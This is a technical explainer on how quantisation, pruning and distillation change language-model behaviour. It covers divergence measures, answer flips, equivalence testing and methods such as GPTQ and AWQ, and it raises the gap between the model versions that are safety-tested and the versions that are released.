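# Distillation, quantisation and pruning of language models, and how they change behaviour after training

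## What is done to a language model between training and release?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers adjusted during training. The trained model is often too large for the machines people want to run it on, or too expensive to serve to many users at once, so engineers make it smaller. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, pruning removes some of them, and distillation uses the trained model to train a different, usually smaller one.

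Developers use these methods to cut costs and hope to keep the model's behaviour the same. Whether they succeed matters for safety. A developer or outside auditor tests one version of a model, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon and counting the refusals, but people may later use a version that nobody tested this way.

### How a model produces text

Language models work with tokens: short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models, the French developer Mistral AI gives a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. From the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these numbers logits. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function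 called the softmax converts them into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the sampling temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The program draws one token from it, adds that token to the text and starts again.

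If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2.2 and 0, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 would flatten this to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 would sharpen it to 0.99 and 0.01. As the temperature approached zero, the probability of picking the first token would approach 1. Test results therefore depend on the temperature. The notes on the download page for Moonshot AI's model *Kimi K2 Thinking* specify a temperature of 1.0 for every benchmark but one. At that temperature the same question can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next, so a refusal test measures how often the model refuses.

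Any change to the weights is likely to shift the logits, and the distribution with them. The usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For an original distribution *P* and an altered one *Q* it is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) )

If rounding the weights changes the two tokens' probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the direction of the comparison, so treating (0.8, 0.2) as the original gives about 0.044 instead.

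The effect of a divergence of 0.037 depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature near zero, the two models in this example write the same token, because the first token is still the more likely one in both. At a temperature of 1, the altered model writes the second token twice as often as the original. If the first token opens a refusal and the second opens a helpful reply, the altered model starts a helpful reply in one attempt out of five, compared with one in ten for the original.

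### Pretraining, post-training and refusals

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Mistral AI cites 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

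Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations with good replies. Developers then have the model write its own replies and reinforce the better ones. For the instruction-following Ministral models, Mistral AI sampled two replies to each prompt, used a separate reward model to rank them, and trained the model to favour the higher-ranked one.

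Refusals come largely from this second phase. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes post-training the model on "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" alongside its other tasks. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so changing those weights can change it too. xAI also adds safeguards outside the weights. It begins every conversation in its API with a fixed text that reminds the model of the safety policy, and it filters what users send. Someone who downloads a model's published weights gets the trained refusals but has to supply any filters separately.

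### What the weights weigh

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and most language models have used 16. The full-precision model is the 16-bit version that the developer trained or first published. Multiplying the number of weights by the size of each gives the memory needed to store them. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates this for a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which takes 140 GB at two bytes (16 bits) per weight and 35 GB at half a byte (4 bits).

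| Bits per weight | Distinct bit patterns | Memory for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 70 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 35 GB |

An H100, a widely used data-centre chip from NVIDIA, has 80 GB of memory. The 16-bit version needs two of them, while the 4-bit version fits on one with memory left over. The server needs that memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress. With the dimensions that Harvard Edge lists for the model (80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head, 2 bytes per number), a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up about 1.3 GB. The page itself gives 160 MB, which is too low by a factor of about eight.

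Smaller weights also move through the chip faster. NVIDIA says that *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, its 8-bit version of a Meta model, takes about half the disk space and memory of the original and runs 1.5 times as fast on an H100. Other downloads don't shrink in proportion to the number of bits, because engineers tend to leave some parts of a model at higher precision. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K2 Thinking takes up 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for its predecessor Kimi K2, and tentatively attributed the difference to 4-bit storage.

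### Three methods

Quantisation replaces each stored number with a nearby value from a much smaller set, so the rounded weights remain in the model with slightly different values. In post-training quantisation, an engineer does this to a finished model without training it further, often using calibration data, a small text sample used to estimate which rounding errors matter most. NVIDIA used a collection of news articles to calibrate its 8-bit Llama. The model's page names one evaluation dataset, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that doesn't test whether the rounded model still refuses the requests the original refused.

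In quantisation-aware training, developers simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI says it used this method because models that reason at length before answering write very long outputs, and rounding such models after training often lowers their performance substantially. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it also simulated 4-bit rounding during post-training, mainly in the experts, which are parallel sub-networks that take up much of the model's memory. The model uses only a few of them for any one token. When the model generated text during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek ran it on real 4-bit weights. The rounded version of such a model is the one the developer meant people to use, so describing it as a rounded copy of a 16-bit original no longer fits well.

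Pruning removes parts of a model, such as single weights or whole layers. Engineers have to choose which parts the model can best do without. Mistral AI, for example, scored each layer by the ratio of the size of its outputs to the size of its inputs, and kept the layers with the highest scores. It also narrowed the remaining layers.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be text or the teacher's whole next-token distribution. If they are distributions, training typically reduces the KL divergence between teacher and student. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models from other companies on R1's outputs.

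Writers disagree about whether distillation counts as compression. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners, includes it alongside quantisation and pruning. Others reserve the term for methods that shrink an existing model, as quantisation and pruning do, whereas distillation trains another one. The distinction matters because the distilled model's abilities and refusals depend on what that training covered.

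In practice, the methods are combined. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes distilling first and then quantising as a typical combination, and adds that the order matters because each step changes the model that the next one works on. Combinations can be easy to miss. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) loaded its teacher in 8-bit form to save memory, so its students learned from a model that was already quantised.

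### From the final checkpoint to the user

Kimi K3 is a Moonshot AI model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot applied quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward, so the finished model already stores its expert weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4.

People first used K3 through Moonshot's own apps and its API, which lets other programs send prompts to a model running on the provider's machines. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by 27 July 2026. Users of a hosted model get it with the settings the provider has chosen, which can differ even between two products of one company. For the earlier K2 Thinking, Moonshot warned that chatting on its website might not reproduce the published scores, because the chat mode offered fewer tools and allowed fewer steps. Providers also keep changing the weights. In *GPT-5.6*, its safety report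 on the model of that name, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models and warns that scores for recent snapshots of older models may differ slightly from those in earlier reports.

Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can convert them again. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a download from a company unconnected with K3's training, changes the expert weights from MXFP4 to a different 4-bit format. In the original, 32 weights share one scaling factor; in VESSL's version 128 do, which makes the rounding grid coarser. The reward is speed, about 18 per cent more text per second on the same chips. VESSL reran four benchmarks:

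| Benchmark | Published Kimi K3 score | VESSL's version | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.9 | ±3.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.6 | 80.3 | ±1.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 82.0 | ±7.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 56.9 | ±5.8 |

All the differences are within the margin of error, but the margins are wide. VESSL notes that its test set-up differed from the one behind the published figures, and warns readers not to treat the apparent gain on AA-LCR as an improvement. All four tests measure ability, and the page lists no refusal test of the converted model. The page also reprints Moonshot's results on 45 benchmarks for the model before conversion, which someone skimming could easily mistake for the converted model's scores.

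The smaller models in a family are further removed from the original, and the Ministral models are the better documented example. Mistral AI pruned the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion weights to 14 billion, then trained the result to match the parent model's next-token distributions. It pruned and trained that model again to make an 8-billion-weight version, and repeated the process to make one with 3 billion. All three score lower than the parent on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH. From largest to smallest, they score 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2 on TriviaQA, against the parent's 79.3, and 67.6, 62.6 and 60.1 on MATH, against the parent's 55.8.

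Those are base models. To turn them into assistants, Mistral AI fine-tuned each one with a different and stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and then ran the ranking procedure described above. Ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest reasoning model repeat itself endlessly, so the company used another teacher to stabilise it. A Ministral assistant's weights started from Mistral Small 3.1, but much of its behaviour comes from other models, so how often Mistral Small 3.1 refuses harmful requests would be weak evidence about any of the assistants.

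This report uses three terms to keep these versions apart. The evaluated model is the exact version used in a given test. The released model is the exact version that users download or reach through an API. A modified model is any version made from another by quantisation, pruning or distillation. The evaluated and released models are sometimes the same, or nearly the same. Moonshot, for example, reports all its benchmark results for K2 Thinking at the 4-bit precision in which it published the weights. But the two often differ. xAI ran every evaluation in its Grok 4 Fast model card on a "near-final release checkpoint", and OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in use. OpenAI's approach is a sound way to learn how the model behaves when nothing else catches its mistakes, but it means that the system tested is not the product.

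The gap in these two cases may well be small, and each developer has disclosed it. A third party's 4-bit download may have had no safety testing at all, so readers have only the original developer's results. This leaves open which of the versions in use the published tests cover, and how far their results apply to the rest.

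## How can one tell whether two versions of a model behave the same?

Two versions of a model can be the same in several senses. The table lists four, from strictest to loosest. Claims about compressed models often rely on the loosest.

| Level of sameness | How to check it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Compare the files | Software, hardware, settings and filters |
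| Identical next-token distributions | Run both versions on the same text and compare their probabilities | Behaviour on other text |
| Same answers item by item | Count the flips | The probabilities behind each answer |
| Same average score | Compare accuracy or perplexity | Which questions each version gets right |

If two versions run on the same set-up and match at one level of comparison, they also match at every looser level, at least on the text tested. The reverse is not true, because two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly.

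Anyone who has both models' files can easily check whether they are identical by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of a file almost certainly changes its hash. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used hashes to confirm that a copy of Llama 3 from a public mirror matched the official release. Quantisation and pruning deliberately change a model's weights, so the compressed model's hashes won't match the original's. People who reach a model through an API can't hash its files, so they need statistical tests on its answers.

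Two copies of a model with identical weights can still produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

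### Comparing distributions

To compare distributions fairly, researchers feed both models the same text and record the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. If each model generated its own text instead, one early difference in wording would leave them continuing different texts.

A simpler measure than KL divergence is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

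TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

In the earlier example, rounding changed two tokens' probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). The total variation is 0.1, the amount of probability that moved from one token to the other.

Across 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models, Felicio found that the share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation (median ratio 1.05). KL divergence was harder to translate into changed tokens. If every logit moves by a small amount proportional to ε, the gap between the two leading tokens also changes in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence grows with ε². Halving the divergence therefore reduces the number of changed tokens by only about 30 per cent.

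The conversion from KL divergence to the rate of changed tokens varied fourfold between models and texts, because a few tokens can account for most of an average KL divergence. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different original models and texts, using pairs whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent. The compressed model with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 11 per cent of pairs and the lower total variation in 1 per cent. A published KL figure is therefore most useful for comparing compressed copies of one model on one text.

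Very small KL figures can also be wrong because of the software that computes them. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, understated the average divergence of two nearly lossless 8-bit models by 19.0 and 4.4 per cent. With one common setting, the function returned exactly zero.

The word "lossless" can mislead too. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a version of Qwen3-8B with an average of 5.7 bits per weight "distribution-lossless". When this version and the original model were both run on the original's replies to 15 prompts, their most likely next token matched more than 96 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent, they would still differ at about 12 positions in a 300-token reply.

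A low average divergence between two versions' predictions is little evidence that they behave the same on kinds of text the comparison left out. Measuring divergence on encyclopaedia articles, for example, reveals almost nothing about refusals. Even when the test text includes refusals, the average can hide a difference in when the versions refuse, because the opening words determine the kind of reply and most of the tokens after them are routine.

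### What average scores hide

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantisation, it gets 40 of those 700 wrong but correctly answers 35 questions it used to get wrong.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 70.0 to 69.5 per cent, but 75 of the 1,000 answers have flipped. The same two accuracy figures could result from anywhere between 5 and 605 flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that average accuracy cannot guarantee stable answers.

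The criticism goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four Microsoft researchers that introduced flips as a measure of compressed language models. The researchers tested six quantisation schemes, mostly on chat models from the Llama 2 family (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and the Yi family (6 and 34 billion). Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. One scheme that rounded only the weights, to 8 bits, caused hardly any flips. Flips also rose steadily when the researchers pruned weights or dropped layers, even where accuracy barely changed.

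Harder tests produced more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 per cent of answers on MMLU but 3 to 6 per cent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 per cent.

Rounding errors correct nearly as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. A small disturbance can change the answer only when this margin is narrow, and margins tend to be narrower when the model is wrong. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At least about a third of the changed wrong answers would be expected to become right, since each question has only three other options.

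Perplexity, the other common average, has a similar weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to choosing among four equally likely tokens. If compression makes some tokens less likely and others more likely, the changes can cancel in the average. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, removed half the weights of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, and its perplexity rose only from 4.37 to 4.52. On questions that gave too little information to answer, the pruned model chose the stereotyped option 52 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent before pruning. Pruning raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma 2 by 46.5 per cent but left its rate of stereotyped answers at 6.5 per cent.

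### Do all flips matter?

Some flips would have happened without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon ran an unmodified 8-billion-weight Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions at temperature zero (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026). Repeating the same command on the same set-up flipped 1.31 per cent of the answers. Changing the software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. Quantised versions of the model flipped between 4.5 and 12.6 per cent, so variation between runs explains some of those flips but not most.

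Kübler and colleagues criticise the earlier work for missing these background flips, and doubt that a flip rate can identify a damaged model. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7 per cent of answers with no loss of accuracy. Another, which stored the key-value cache and computed attention in 8 bits, flipped 9.0 per cent and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. They propose testing whether more than half of the flips go from right to wrong, which is a version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

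A test for a drop in accuracy suits a buyer who wants to know whether a model got worse. It can't establish that the model's behaviour stayed the same, because a version that got 400 previously correct answers wrong and 400 previously wrong answers right would pass. Those 800 changes matter to someone relying on a safety test of the original model, since the new version may respond differently to the same request.

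Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared the changes caused by quantisation with those caused by restarting the server. They tested two Cloudflare models that choose from a fixed list of options, and compared each quantised version with a 16-bit version on the same software. On 2,400 questions, restarting an identically configured server changed between 0 and 22 decisions, 8-bit quantisation changed 21 to 51, and 4-bit quantisation changed 84 to 139. The 8-bit version that changed the fewest decisions was therefore hard to tell from the noisiest restart, but every 4-bit version changed many more decisions than any restart. The results come from one device and one family of models, and other hardware may be noisier.

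Most of the changes occurred on questions where the original model's top probability was low. In the smaller model, the 16 per cent of questions with a top probability below 0.7 accounted for all the changes under the mildest 8-bit scheme and 86 per cent of those under the coarsest 4-bit scheme. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether disagreement between two quantised copies can indicate that a particular answer is wrong.

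Such flips can result from very small changes in probability. If rounding moves an option's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 the model was already giving both answers about equally often. That is a fair reason to discount these flips, but they still affect the person who receives the new answer. In a refusal test, the requests that a model refuses only some of the time are also the ones that someone looking for a weak spot would try first. Flips also occur on answers that were not close, as the coarsest 4-bit scheme changed 28 of the 19,233 answers on which the larger Cloudflare model had been at least 90 per cent confident, or about 1 in 700.

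Flip counts can also miss a real change. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) found that quantisation shifted the internal answer scores of models that read images, while their yes-or-no answers stayed nearly constant. A refusal test at a temperature of zero would show no flip if refusing became less likely but was still the more likely reply. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, and researchers have also used them in bias tests and to check how closely a student model agrees with its teacher.

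### Showing equivalence

In the worked example, 40 of 75 flips went from right to wrong. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 40 or more would go that way about 32 per cent of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the two versions are equally accurate, because the smaller a test is, the more likely it is to miss a real loss of accuracy. On a test of 200 questions, with 8 answers lost and 7 gained, the percentages would be the same and the result would again not be significant, but the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy would widen to between a loss of 3.7 points and a gain of 2.7.

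An equivalence test assumes that two versions differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then has to rule out a larger one in either direction. Schuirmann described the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, in 1987. At the usual 5 per cent level, the versions pass if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026), for example, applied this procedure with a margin of 2 points to models trained to shorten their reasoning.

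For paired answers with a flip rate *f*, the standard error of the change in accuracy over *n* questions is about √(*f*/*n*). With *f* = 0.075 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.87 points, and the interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9. The two versions therefore only just meet a 2-point margin for equivalence, and the data do not show equivalence within 1 point. With 200 questions, the data would not show equivalence at either margin.

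The number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing, when the true difference is zero, depends on the flip rate. For a margin *m* it is about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *f* / *m*²

which comes to about 1,600 questions for a margin of 2 points in this example and 6,400 for 1 point. Flips thus matter even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because more of them mean that a test needs more questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give 1,160 and 4,640. With that many questions the chance of passing is only about 60 per cent, because the interval has to stay inside the margin on both sides.

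Singh examined 16 claims in papers, model pages and vendor documents that a compressed model was equivalent or nearly equivalent to its original. None had set a margin in advance for how much the two could differ. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. The records cover only what people chose to publish, so they can't show how often compression does harm in general.

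Two versions can pass an equivalence test on accuracy despite the 75 flips. A tester who cares about refusals has to set a margin for the difference in refusal rate, and that margin may have to be very small for dangerous requests.

### When no failures appear

Suppose a modified model refuses all *n* harmful requests in a test. If the true rate at which it fails to refuse such requests is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. No failures in *n* trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

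| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Blagojevich and Sunderland give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent for restarts that changed no decisions across 2,400 questions. The rule of three (3/*n*) gives 0.125 per cent, and their figure is higher because they used a two-sided interval. A single failure raises the rule's bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials.

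Rare failures matter when a model has many users. A model that failed on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests would fail about 100 times in a million of them. A test of 300 requests can miss a large difference between two versions. A version that fails once in 200 requests has a 22 per cent chance of getting through the test without a failure, and would then look no different from one that fails once in 10,000.

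The trials also have to be independent and resemble the requests that people will make. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred requests are far weaker evidence than thirty thousand unrelated requests, since a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse another.

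## How does quantisation store a model in fewer bits?

When an answer flips between a model and its quantised version, the change starts as rounding errors in individual weights. Quantisation methods differ in how they choose the allowed values and in how they keep the errors from adding up.

### Rounding a group of weights

A quantised file holds small whole numbers in place of the original weights. It also holds a scale *s*, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values, and in some formats a zero point *z*, the whole number that stands for zero. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the usual formula for *b* bits:

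*q* = clamp( round(*x* / *s*) + *z*, 0, 2ᵇ − 1 )

*x̂* = *s* × (*q* − *z*)

The first line converts a weight *x* into a stored number *q*. The clamp function moves any result outside the range to the nearer end of it. The second line recovers an approximate weight *x̂* when the model runs.

Weights are usually spread about evenly on both sides of zero, so many methods set the zero point to 0 and allow negative stored numbers. Four bits can then represent the integers from −8 to 7. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) describes a variant called the restricted range, which drops the lowest number to make the grid symmetric. For 4 bits that leaves −7 to 7, and the scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 7. If a group contains the weights 0.70, 0.23, −0.04 and 0.06, the scale is 0.10.

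| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05, but this is a large change relative to the small weights. One becomes zero and another grows by two thirds. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.23 to 0.24, the stored number would still be 2. Rounding can therefore erase the small weight changes that developers make to remove an ability.

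This group is lopsided, so a zero point helps. Dividing the range from −0.04 to 0.70 into 15 steps gives a scale of about 0.049 and a zero point of 1. The recovered weights are 0.69, 0.25, −0.05 and 0.05. The file also has to store the zero point, and the chip has to do more arithmetic.

### Groups and the cost of their scales

A single large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. Adding a weight of 2.8 to the example raises the scale to 0.40, and the other four weights become 0.80, 0.40, 0 and 0. Engineers limit this damage by giving each small group of weights, often 32 to 128, its own scale.

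A 16-bit scale shared by *g* weights adds 16/*g* bits to each weight, which is 0.125 bits for groups of 128 and 0.5 bits for groups of 32. In a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, the scales would take up 1.1 GB or 4.4 GB on top of the 35 GB for the weights.

Using smaller groups takes more storage but improves accuracy, most visibly at very low precision. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounded OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights, to 2 bits. Its perplexity rose from 8.34 to 9.58 with groups of 128 and to 8.94 with groups of 32. Labels such as "2-bit" and "4-bit" omit the group size, which affects both storage and accuracy.

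### Weights, activations and the cache

Engineers can quantise a model's activations and key-value cache as well as its weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the text and passes from layer to layer, and the key-value cache stores some of them for later use. The label W4A16, for example, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

With W4A16, the chip expands the weights to 16 bits just before multiplying them, so the arithmetic is no faster. The gain comes from moving less data. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) timed a 7-billion-weight Llama on a desktop graphics chip. The model read a 200-token prompt in 10 milliseconds but took 310 milliseconds to write 20 tokens, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token it writes. With W8A8, the chip can also multiply in 8 bits, which suits servers that handle many requests at once.

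Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them are much larger than the rest. For each token, a layer receives a list of thousands of activations, and each position in the list is called a channel. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *SmoothQuant* that outlier channels held values about 100 times larger than most others. If the largest activation is 60 and a typical channel stays between −0.6 and 0.6, an 8-bit scale is 60/127, or about 0.47. The typical channel can then use only three of the 255 grid values: −0.47, 0 and 0.47.

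When Xiao and colleagues rounded the activations of a 66-billion-weight OPT model to 8 bits with one scale per token, its average accuracy on four tests fell from 69.5 to 32.9 per cent. Using one scale per channel kept accuracy at 69.4 per cent, but chips can't apply such scales efficiently. Each output of a layer is a sum over all channels, so the chip would have to rescale every term before adding it.

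Clipping the outliers doesn't work, because the model depends on them. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found outliers in every layer of models with about 6.7 billion weights or more. At that size the outliers were in only six channels, but setting those channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for six random channels.

Dettmers and colleagues handled the problem by splitting the multiplication, keeping channels with any value above 6 in 16 bits and running the remaining 99.9 per cent in 8. With this method, a 13-billion-weight model kept its original perplexity of 12.45, whereas 8-bit rounding with a single scale for each matrix raised it to 19.08. However, the split slows down smaller models.

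SmoothQuant makes the activations smaller and the weights larger. It divides each channel *j* by a factor *k*ⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same:

*k*ⱼ = max|*X*ⱼ|^α / max|*W*ⱼ|^(1−α)

Here *X* is the activations, *W* is the weights, and α sets how much of the quantisation difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. With α at 0.5, a channel whose activations reach 64 and whose weights reach 0.25 gets a factor of 16. Dividing the activations by 16 and multiplying the weights by 16 gives both a maximum of 4.

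Rotation methods spread an outlier over many channels. For example, multiplying the list (8, 0, 0, 0) by a suitable 4 × 4 matrix gives (4, 4, 4, 4), a vector of the same length whose largest entry is half as big. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse matrix cancels the rotation, so the model's output does not change before rounding. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotation to store the weights, activations and cache of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 in 4 bits, and reported that the model kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. But according to *DFRot* (2024), rotation did little to reduce the 4-bit error for a few rare tokens with exceptionally large activations.

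### GPTQ: correcting errors as they arise

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output, even if that means larger errors in some weights. For a layer with weights *W* and calibration inputs *X*, it searches for rounded weights *Ŵ* that make ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖² small.

1. Run calibration text through the model and record the layer's inputs. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from randomly crawled web pages.
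2. Compute *H* = 2*XX*ᵀ. This is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error, and its entries measure how strongly each pair of inputs varies together.
3. Round the first column of weights.
4. In each row, adjust all the weights that are still unrounded, so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. If *w* is the weight in column *c*, and *ŵ* its rounded value, the adjustment is −(*w* − *ŵ*) / [*H*⁻¹]₍c,c₎ times column *c* of *H*⁻¹.
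5. Move to the next column, and continue until the whole layer is on the grid.

Suppose two weights are both 0.23, the grid step is 0.10, and the two inputs each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.20, then adds 0.8 × 0.03 to the second, because the second input tends to be high when the first is. The second weight becomes 0.254, which rounds to 0.30. This is 0.07 from its original value instead of 0.03, but the average squared error of the output falls from 0.0032 to 0.0024.

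An earlier method rounded the weights in each row in a separate order, always picking the weight that would add the least error next. Frantar and colleagues found that using the same fixed order for every row works almost as well in large layers. All the rows can then share one inverse Hessian, and rounding OPT-175B took about four hours on a single chip.

### AWQ: a finer grid for the weights that matter

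Lin and colleagues first rounded the weights of a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1 per cent of the weight channels in 16 bits and compared different ways of choosing them. Choosing the channels with the largest weights barely helped (22.37), and choosing at random did not help (24.23). Choosing the channels that receive the largest activations lowered perplexity to 11.39.

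Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is hard to do efficiently on chips, so AWQ protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor *k* before rounding and dividing the matching activations by *k*. The rounding error stays about the same size, but the division shrinks its effect on the output by a factor of *k*.

Suppose that the weight 0.23 in the first table's group is the one with the large activation. Doubling it gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.50. Because the activation is halved, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.25, so the error drops from 0.03 to 0.02. With a factor of 4, the weight would become 0.92, the new maximum of the group. The scale would rise to 0.13, and 0.06, which previously rounded to 0.10, would round to zero. Lin and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the OPT model, where a factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and a factor of 4 gave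 12.36.

AWQ therefore searches for the factors. It sets each channel's *k* to that channel's average activation size raised to a power α, tries values of α from 0 to 1, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text. The algebra is the same as in SmoothQuant, but AWQ leaves the activations in 16 bits.

### What calibration data leave unprotected

GPTQ relies on the calibration text more than AWQ does, because its corrections depend on inputs varying together as they did in that text. In the example with two weights of 0.23, if the inputs had an average product of −0.8 on another kind of text, GPTQ's weights would give an average squared error of 0.0092, against 0.0004 for plain rounding.

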